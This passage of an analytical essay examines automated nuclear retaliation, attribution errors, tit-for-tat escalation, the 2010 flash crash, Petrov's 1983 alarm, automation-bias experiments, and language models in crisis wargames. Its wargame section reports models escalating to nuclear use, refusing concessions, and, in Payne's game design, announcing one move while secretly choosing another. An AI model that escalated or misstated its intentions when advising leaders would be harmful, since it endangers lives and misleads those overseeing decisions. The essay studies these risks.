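Each percentage point of false-alarm risk cancels a percentage point of deterrence. This hardly matters in a short crisis, because with p at 95% and q at 5%, the difference is still 90 percentage points.

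Over a longer period, the risk of a mistaken launch could matter a great deal. A 5% chance each year adds up to about 40% over ten years. Suppose the enemy's leaders believe that a surprise attack on the machine and its missiles would cut the chance of retaliation to 30%. If they also expected the machine to stay switched on for the decade, they would have a better chance of escaping nuclear attack by striking first, which the machine was built to prevent.

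The fear of accidents can still help a state win a quick concession. The British public thought an automated system more likely to fire by mistake, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that such a fear could encourage a target to back down during a crisis. But the danger of an accident continues after the crisis for as long as the system is on.

### The same machine behind an invasion

A system that fires when sensors detect a NATO missile would do so whether Russia was defending itself or waging a war of conquest. In the Estonian scenario, Russia would only need to set a different trigger from the one a defender would choose. It would seize territory first and then switch the system on, so NATO would have to either accept the loss or set off a nuclear attack.

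Schelling described the advantage of leaving the enemy the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. This tactic fails if both sides use it. If NATO had automated its defence of Estonia before Russia automated its occupation, neither government could give way after the first shot. Each would want to commit first and make sure the other knew, much as Kahn expected rival governments to race to publish their lists of forbidden acts.

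Schwartz and Horowitz suggest discouraging such systems by threatening sanctions against any state that builds one and by banning automated launch in a treaty, though they accept that verifying compliance might be impossible. They also favour stronger second-strike forces, which would reassure a state that fears a decapitation strike but would do little to dissuade one that wants an automated system for blackmail.

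### Other ways to survive the loss of leaders

A country can prepare for the death of its leaders without letting a computer decide whether to retaliate. O'Brien suggests sending missile submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, as Britain already does. Each British prime minister writes secret instructions for the submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. The letter might order retaliation or forbid it, so an enemy cannot count on either. By Schelling's reasoning, that uncertainty may be enough to deter an attack, because even a modest chance of losing dozens of cities outweighs almost any gain.

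O'Brien also recommends mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. These measures give a surviving president more hours to decide. They also guard against retaliating for a false alarm, since a president who is safe in the air can wait to see whether anything explodes.

Predelegation allows retaliation even if the president dies. Schwartz and Horowitz write that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Schelling thought that part of the motive for such proposals was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make the enemy think so. Predelegation increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war, but an officer can still notice that a report makes no sense.

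Another approach is to remove the weapons that create pressure to launch quickly. Ellsberg would dismantle the Minuteman missiles for this reason. Lowther and McGiffin considered putting new missiles on roads and railways, so that a first strike would miss many of them, but objected that relying on a second strike means accepting that the first strike will kill many Americans. Automated retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight, however. At best it might destroy some that the enemy had held back.

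Each of these measures costs money, and the United States already expected to spend $494 billion on nuclear modernisation over the decade after 2019. An automated system would still require most of that spending, because it would need missiles and communications that survive an attack.

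## What mistakes of blame do to deterrence

Blaming the wrong state weakens deterrence because it lowers p, the chance that an attacker suffers retaliation, and raises q, the chance that a state suffers retaliation without having attacked. When there are several possible attackers, each one's p and q also depend on what the others do.

### Several suspects and one unreliable signal

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal can indicate an attack that didn't happen (a false alarm), miss one that did (a detection failure), or point to the wrong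 attacker (misidentification).

The defender wants to punish only the guilty. If it gains 1 from correct retaliation and loses 3 from mistaken retaliation, it should retaliate only when it is more than 75% sure that its target is guilty.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the attackers affect each other. Attacker A makes 80% of attacks and B makes 20%. The defender notices every attack, the signal points to the right attacker 90% of the time, and the defender retaliates when it is more than 50% sure who attacked. Out of 100 attacks, the signal points to B correctly 18 times and wrongly 8 times. A signal pointing to B is therefore right 69% of the time, which is enough for the defender to retaliate against B.

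Now A attacks much more often, and its share of attacks rises to 95%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the signal correctly points to B 45 times and wrongly points to B 95 times. By Bayes' rule, a signal pointing to B is now right only 32% of the time. Although B has done nothing different and the evidence is as good as before, a careful defender stops punishing B, so B can attack without being punished.

This freedom is limited, because B becomes more suspect as it attacks more. If A went from 80 attacks a year to 380 while B stayed at 20, B could then roughly double its own attacks, to 42, before a signal naming B was again more likely to be right than wrong.

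Baliga and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before, and usually more often. The proof assumes that the defender decides whether to retaliate after seeing the evidence, and that the attackers know how reliable the evidence is. With perfect attribution the effect disappears, because each attacker is punished only for its own attacks.

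As evidence, they point to false flags such as the Russian attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which was made to look like North Korea's work. Such cases show that attackers like to shift blame to a state already under suspicion. But the model predicts that Russia would have attacked less if North Korea had been less active, and these cases don't show that.

In an extension of the model that covers false flags, an attacker is most likely, other things being equal, to imitate a state that is aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender is more willing to believe evidence that points to such a state. A machine that retaliates whenever it recognises a well-known group's methods would therefore make imitating that group more effective.

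### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Governments often assume that better attribution strengthens deterrence. Baliga and colleagues construct an example in which Iran gets better at detecting attacks and suffers more of them. Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It then learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones:

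| How an attack appears to Iran | Israeli attacks, before | Israeli attacks, after | Saudi attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran notices nothing | 1/3 | None | 1/3 |
| It looks Israeli | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| It looks Saudi | None | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the change, an attack that looked Saudi was certainly Saudi, and one that looked Israeli was 76% likely to be Israeli. Iran retaliated in both cases. Israel used 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia used 50%.

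After the change, an attack that looks Saudi could easily be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity, which makes it more likely that an attack that looks Israeli is really Saudi. Iran's confidence that such an attack is Israeli also falls below 75%, so it stops retaliating against Israel, and both countries attack whenever they can.

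Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. Those attacks are now certain to bring retaliation. But an alarm without the code becomes weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained it. In the model's example, the United States retaliates less often after alarms without the code, and North Korea takes 33% of its opportunities to attack, up from 25%.

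Other improvements always help in the model, or at least do no harm. They include reducing false alarms, detecting more attacks without making identification less accurate, and detecting attacks that are then easy to attribute. It can even help to stop detecting attacks that are too ambiguous to punish, since they cast doubt on clearer cases. These results assume that attackers learn about the change. An improvement that stays secret can only help the defender, because it makes retaliation more accurate without changing the attackers' behaviour.

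### What a rule fixed in advance can achieve

Programming a machine to retaliate commits the defender in advance. Baliga and colleagues compare a defender who decides after each signal with one who commits beforehand to the best possible rule. Under the best rule, no attacker attacks more often, and the defender retaliates more after at least one kind of signal. But another of their examples shows that the best rule does not always mean retaliating more after every signal.

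In this example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. A weak signal appears a third of the time, whether or not there was an attack. A strong signal appears after half of all attacks and in a sixth of cases without an attack.

| | Defender decides after the signal | Best rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities the attacker uses | 100% | 50% |
| Retaliation after the weak signal | 50% of the time | Never |
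| Retaliation after the strong signal | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Chance that the strong signal is right | 75% | 50% |

Retaliating after the weak signal deters nobody, because it raises p and q by the same amount. The best rule is to ignore that signal and retaliate more often after the strong one.

The last row of the table, which follows from the example's numbers, shows that half of the retaliation the rule requires would hit a state that had done nothing. This happens because the rule deters so many attacks that false alarms make up a larger share of the strong signals that remain. A politician would often want to make an exception, while a machine would follow the rule every time. This is the best argument for automation in the model, and it is much more persuasive for a cyber operation that takes a server offline for an hour than for a nuclear strike.

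The machine would also need the right rule. In the example with attackers A and B, a machine that always struck whoever the signal indicated would keep B deterred, but once A was making 95% of the attacks, about two thirds of the machine's strikes on B would be for attacks made by A. A machine that kept updating its estimates of who was likely to attack would spare B, leaving B free to attack. Programmers would have to choose between these failures beforehand. They would also need to estimate how active each attacker is, which is hard when it is uncertain who made past attacks.

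In their essay *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga and colleagues recommend committing to hard retaliation when attribution is clear and to restraint when it is ambiguous. They would direct the extra retaliation at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, not the most aggressive ones. A small increase in risk may deter a state that is already close to holding back, but is unlikely to deter one that is determined to attack. Deterring the first state also leaves fewer suspects, which makes it harder for other attackers to hide.

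In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender may use the milder weapon where it would otherwise have used a stronger one. Baliga and colleagues think this result partly supports the spirit of the 2018 US nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. They accept that the model leaves out some objections, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal. The result is also hard to apply to nuclear weapons because a wrongly accused state, if it is nuclear-armed too, may destroy the defender in return.

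### Why deterrence without commitment is never complete

*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt 2019) adapts the model to a single attacker who does not know how strongly the defender can retaliate. The defender can claim to be strong or weak, but cannot prove it without revealing the flaw that its cyber weapon exploits.

They find no situation in which the attacker is always deterred. If it never attacked, every alarm would be false, and a sensible defender would never retaliate. The attacker would then have no reason to hold back. Both sides therefore end up acting unpredictably.

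When the defender's strength is known and its attribution is fairly good, the attacker settles on a frequency of attack that leaves the defender undecided about whether to retaliate after an alarm. Let β be the chance of an attack, π₁ the chance of an alarm after an attack, π₂ the chance of a false alarm, r the defender's benefit from correct retaliation and w its cost from a mistake. The defender is undecided if

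β × π₁ × r = (1 − β) × π₂ × w.

If π₁ is 90%, π₂ is 10%, r is 0.5 and w is 1 (invented values), β is about 18%. Cutting false alarms to 1% would lower β to about 2%. The harm that retaliation does to the attacker is not in the equation. If that harm increases while r stays the same, the defender retaliates less often and the attacker attacks just as often.

A machine would change this result, because it would retaliate after an alarm even when the odds no longer justified retaliating. It could in principle deter the attacker completely, but then every strike it made would be a mistake, because the attacker would not have attacked.

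A defender's claims about its strength can also change the chance of attack. With one set of invented values, a partly truthful claim reduces that chance from 77.2% to 71.5%. With another, the defender gains slightly from a claim that raises it from 26% to 72.9%, which Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence". The defender gains because the extra attacks come mostly when it is strong and can answer them well, and because a larger share of its retaliation hits a guilty party. They kept both findings in the 2022 journal version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*.

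The second finding only weakly supports inviting attacks. The defender's expected loss falls only from 0.260 to 0.249, while attacks nearly triple. The example also assumes that the defender receives a false alarm half the time when there is no attack. It shows that anti-deterrence is possible, but gives no reason to think it is common.

### Two automatic retaliators

Both models end when the defender retaliates. But a state that suffers retaliation may strike back, especially if it did nothing to provoke the retaliation. Suppose two states each have a machine that follows tit for tat. In each round, the machine strikes if it attributes a strike in the previous round to the other state, and otherwise does nothing. If neither machine ever makes an error, the two states can stay at peace forever.

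If machine A wrongly concludes that B has struck, it strikes B, B answers in the next round, A answers that, and the two take turns indefinitely. Every strike after the first correctly answers a real one. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) notes that only another mistake can restore peace. But another mistake can also start a second chain of strikes, so that both machines strike in every round.

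Suppose each machine misreads a round with probability e, and is equally likely to miss a real strike as to perceive one that did not happen. Let s be the share of rounds in which each machine strikes in the long run. A machine strikes either because the other struck and it noticed, or because the other did not strike and it made an error:

s = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e.

This simplifies to 2se = e, so s = 1/2. The error rate cancels out, so each machine strikes half the time however rare the errors are. Rarer errors only delay this. If the machines start at peace and e is 1%, each machine's chance of striking in a given round reaches 25% after about 34 rounds and 43% after 100. If e is 0.1%, it takes about 350 rounds to reach 25%.

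*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit for tat does drastically worse when players make errors, however rare the errors are. *Another side of Tit For Tat* (Glynatsi, 2017) checked this with simulated matches of 500 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes made errors scored about the same as a tit-for-tat player facing an opponent who chose at random.

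The figure of one half depends on both kinds of error being equally common. If f is the chance of perceiving a strike that did not happen and m is the chance of missing a real one, the same reasoning gives

s = f / (f + m).

A false alarm starts an exchange of strikes, which continues until a machine fails to detect a strike. Highly destructive strikes are hard to miss, so the false alarm rate f could easily be higher than the miss rate m. If f is 1% and m is 0.1%, each machine strikes 91% of the time.

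The calculation suits repeated cyberattacks better than nuclear war, which might not last many rounds. With three or more states, a misattributed attack could also draw in a state that was not involved. In their essay, Baliga and colleagues imagine Iranian hackers stealing American fighter-jet plans through a server in China. The United States responds by disabling Chinese military networks, China then causes blackouts around Washington, and an American missile kills two dozen Chinese programmers. But they also point out that misattribution might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading, because a state that cannot tell who struck it may not retaliate.

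### Forgiveness and delay

A machine can end these exchanges by sometimes letting an apparent attack pass. Suppose it ignores a random share g of the attacks it perceives. This makes false alarms less likely to cause a strike and has the same effect as missing more real ones. With a 1% error rate in both directions, the results are:

| Apparent attacks that each machine ignores | Rounds in which each machine strikes | Harm from retaliation needed to deter, compared with the gain from attacking |
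|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.02 times |
| 10% | 7.6% | 1.13 times |
| One third | 1.9% | 1.53 times |
| Half | 1.0% | 2.04 times |

The last column shows the loss of deterrence. It covers only the next round, in which an attack raises the chance of retaliation by (1 − g)(1 − 2e). If retaliation would hurt an attacker ten times as much as the attack would benefit it, the machine could ignore half of all apparent attacks and still deter. If the harm would only slightly exceed the benefit, even a little forgiveness would make attacking worthwhile. Molander likewise concluded that some generosity can repair tit for tat without inviting exploitation.

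An enemy can take advantage of predictable forgiveness. A rule called tit for two tats retaliates only after two strikes in a row. With a 1% error rate, two machines following it would each strike in only about one round in 10,000. But an enemy who knew the rule could attack every second round and almost never be punished. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a fixed rule that corrects errors without letting an enemy exploit it, partly by returning to ordinary tit for tat if the other player alone attacks twice in a row.

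Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who struck by mistake accepts the punishment without striking back. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that contrition restored cooperation faster than generosity did when the other players had also adapted to errors. But they studied players who accidentally made the wrong move. A machine that blames the wrong country treats its strike as justified, so contrition would not apply until someone found the mistake.

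A delay lowers s only if the machine uses it to gather new evidence. Waiting an hour before each strike would slow the exchange but leave s at one half. Suppose the machine makes a second, independent check during the delay, and strikes only if both checks indicate an attack. If each check has a 1% error rate, f falls to 0.01% and m rises to about 2%, so each machine strikes in only about 0.5% of rounds. The chance of punishing a real attack falls only from 99% to 98%.

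That is a very small loss if the defender's weapons survive the delay. It could be much larger if the attack might destroy them, or if the attacker can achieve its aim before the reply arrives. The benefit would be smaller if the same planted evidence could fool both checks.

Governments have so far behaved more like forgiving players than strict ones. The Cato Institute reports that in data on cyber operations from 2000 to 2016, attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. This is good evidence that not every cyberattack leads to escalation. But people decided how to respond to those attacks, and often did nothing. Machines that always retaliated would remove that restraint.

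### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets provide a real case of automatic systems reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was already down 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

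Ten minutes before the steepest fall, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. The regulators' findings, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints in summary, call this a "hot potato" effect. These firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Their trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster, as if the market could absorb more. But there were few real buyers, and the added volume came from other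 programs reacting to its own sales.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The price had just reached its low for the day. After the pause, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

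The selling program was probably not the only cause. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of using software to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. Researchers still disagree about what set off the crash. If false orders contributed, the trading programs were reacting to planted evidence as well as to each other.

The May 2010 market crash supports the worry that machines can produce a disaster that none of their owners intended, faster than people can understand it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the regulators' full findings to 30 September, almost five months later. The crash also shows that a very short delay can help.

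The analogy fails in several ways, most of which make war more dangerous than a market crash. The trading programs were built to make money or limit losses, not to punish anyone. When prices fell far enough, bargain hunters had a selfish reason to buy and stop the fall, but nobody profits in the same way from ending an exchange of missiles. Stock exchanges could also cancel some of the most absurd trades afterwards, while nobody can cancel a strike that has killed people. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* describes plans to make the rules for cancelling trades clearer.

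The biggest difference is that everyone trading the contract used the same exchange, which could stop them all at once. No authority can do this to two hostile states. They could agree to build a pause into their machines, but each would have to trust that the other had not secretly removed it, and a state that paused alone would risk being attacked while it waited.

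## Whether human judgement makes the decision safer

An automatic pause helped to end the flash crash, but a person checked the Soviet computer's report of an American missile attack on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, an engineer and lieutenant colonel in the Air Defence Forces, was on a 12-hour shift at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that analysed data from the Oko warning satellites. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that the system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to react to a launch. That night it reported one intercontinental missile from the United States and then four more. Petrov suspected a false alarm and waited for corroborating evidence, which never arrived, according to Surf Wiki's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*.

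Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so the exhaust of a rising missile would show up against dark space. Around the autumn equinox, the Sun and a satellite were briefly positioned so that clouds near the missile fields reflected light straight into the sensor.

According to bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident*, Petrov based his judgement on his belief that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars had also detected nothing, and he knew that the satellite system, Oko, was new and had faults. Programmers could have written rules about the number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation, and a machine following those rules would also have held back. Petrov's distrust of the system is harder to program, because the designers would have to decide how far to distrust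 their own work. Oko's designers were proud that a computer assessed the launches instead of a person.

Knowledge of politics would have made the alarm more believable that night. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, at a particularly tense time. Petrov's argument about numbers was also incomplete, because a few missiles could have been the start of a larger attack, like the blinding shot that Russian officers feared in 1995. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Another careful officer could have seen the same screen and reported an attack.

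Soviet procedure gave Petrov less power over the outcome than Sweeney (2022) suggests in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, which repeats the popular view that he may have saved the world. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov telephoned his superiors to insist that it was false. At least three higher levels would have assessed the alarm before anyone acted on it, and the radars would still have shown no missiles. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would in any case have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, and even Korobushin's timetable for launch on warning required radar confirmation.

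If Petrov's superiors had believed the alarm, the most likely result would have been the preliminary command, which allowed a later launch but did not order one. He therefore probably did not prevent a war single-handedly, but he gave the officers above him a reason to doubt the computer. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

### The "human safeguards" of 1980

Three years earlier, after the false alarms of June 1980, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written to President Carter that "human safeguards" ensured there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", according to the National Security Archive. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told the Soviet ambassador much the same.

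Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this was too optimistic. According to the Archive's summary of his argument, the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, because nervous officers might have launched bombers. Sagan also thought that organisations learn poorly from near misses. In his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for false alarms that were symptoms of deeper problems in the command system's design, and they had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

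The record partly supports him. In March 1980 NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent another alarm like November's. Less than three months later, the faulty chip produced the next series of alarms. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had already warned that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

Officials did learn from the false alarms. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. The Pentagon then planned special alarms to make operators check incoming warning messages, and it required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. These changes were useful, but Brown's claim of "no chance" remains unproven, because officers dismissed the 1979 and 1980 alarms when few of them expected a war that day.

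### What a person can add

A person can know things that no sensor measures, such as whether the other government has just proposed talks. A person can also doubt a system that its designers trusted, and wait when no rule says to. But a president who has a few minutes to choose and only the machine's assessment to go on may simply approve it.

Waiting can also harm an officer's career. The American crews who took eight minutes over an alarm were fired, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during a Soviet alarm.

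How much safety a human in the loop adds depends on what share of false alarms that person rejects. Suppose a convincing false alarm reaches a leader once every ten years (an invented rate). A leader who rejects 90% of them would launch by mistake about once a century. A leader who sees only the machine's summary and rejects 10% would launch by mistake about every 11 years, which is hardly better than every ten years under full automation.

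### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. Both can be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system failed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy weapons, and established practice favoured its automated settings. Three people died. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. (The Kahn in both papers is Lauren Kahn, not Herman Kahn of the doomsday machine.)

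Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

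Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. About half of the random advice would have agreed with their first answer, so they probably switched in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed. With AI advice, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while more knowledge makes them aware of the technology's limits.

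These percentages include people who sensibly accepted good advice. Participants got only 53% right in the practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice.

The follow-up study used people closer to those who would run a warning system. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 participants from the first study who were 25 or younger and had attended university:

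| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, estimated share when the advice was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets had also done better during practice, getting 77% right against the public's 52%. If those scores held in the easier rounds, wrong advice changed the minds of roughly a third of the members of the public who were right at first, and about a tenth of the cadets who were. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested.

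The 45% in the last row probably overstates algorithm aversion, which is how Kahn and colleagues interpret it. They analysed about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so the 45% seems to include many people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

The study gives some reason to hope that training helps, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of ability or of the three years between the two surveys. It also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Nobody in either study faced consequences for a wrong answer.

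A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better AI could therefore produce fewer false alarms while making operators less likely to question the ones that remain.

### Crisis games played by language models

A leader who asks a language model for advice in a crisis also has to consider whether the model tends to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider and five co-authors (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated simulated conflicts in some form, in rare cases to nuclear use.

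Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it faced itself:

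| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

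GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. But a missile warning always comes with a deadline, and a model that looks cautious in a test without one might not be cautious during a warning.

The accidents in Payne's games resemble an automated system misfiring. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. The opponent could see what had happened and who had done it, but not whether it was deliberate.

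Other tests found much less nuclear use. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put models in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson explicitly told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal matters more than the model's disposition, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a menu.

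*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

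The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A president who asked only once could receive advice to threaten a nuclear strike without learning that the same model might give different advice if asked again.

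Seemingly minor details can also change the models' advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) told models that their leaders expected them to win a game in which a nuclear launch brought instant victory and no retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in that game recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In their own test, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

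None of these games can show what human leaders would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the games provide data only about language models. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, while officials voice their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from those doubts. This explanation is plausible, but League and Dawson's results suggest that the design of the game may matter as much.

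Matlin (2026), in *Position*, recommends using such games to look for failures in AI advisers, but opposes basing military plans or crisis responses on them without an auditable safety case. He warns that a language model may both choose a player's moves and decide their consequences, so that its mistakes become facts in the simulated world. Good results in a game would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe to consult, though bad ones would be a good reason to keep it away from a real crisis.

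### What promises of human control cover

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Scharre and Depp call the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on launch decisions a valuable first step. The agreement is a political statement, not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's software to check compliance.

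If a state promises that people will decide whether to launch, software could still identify a hot spot as a missile, merge the satellite and radar data, report a 97% chance of attack and rank one reply above the others. The president would then choose, and the state would have kept its promise even if the 97% was badly wrong. Russia's warning system already moves between threat levels automatically, which is compatible with such a promise. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, separates nuclear command into functions, including the assessment and consultation that precede a decision, and notes that each could use AI differently. A rule that covers only the launch order does not restrict the use of AI in the other functions.

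American policy goes further. The 2022 posture review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. Attack assessment informs those decisions, so these promises require some human involvement in the assessment. They do not specify how much time that person must have, or require access to data that the software has not processed, so an operator who presses "accept" after ten seconds could satisfy the wording.

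In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This policy is a useful barrier against an automated American retaliation system, but it would do little to help a president whose decision rested on a false assessment.

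In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control and oversight. More than a hundred states voted for it and fewer than ten against, but the opponents included the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals. Their votes suggest that they prefer to set their own terms. The votes do not show that either country wants machines to launch missiles, since both have said that people will decide.

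A stronger promise would cover the assessment itself. It could require that operators see the raw sensor data, that at least one person form a judgement before seeing the software's conclusion, and that nobody be punished for reporting doubt. Other states would struggle to verify any of this, but a government would have good reason to adopt these rules even if no rival did.

### AI that advises commanders

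Supporters of AI advice usually agree that a person should decide. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation wants American planners to use AI to predict how an adversary would react. Peters imagines a model that estimates China's response to a conventional American strike on a naval base on Hainan island. It might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this estimate as one input to their decision. Peters concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts such reactions better than people do.

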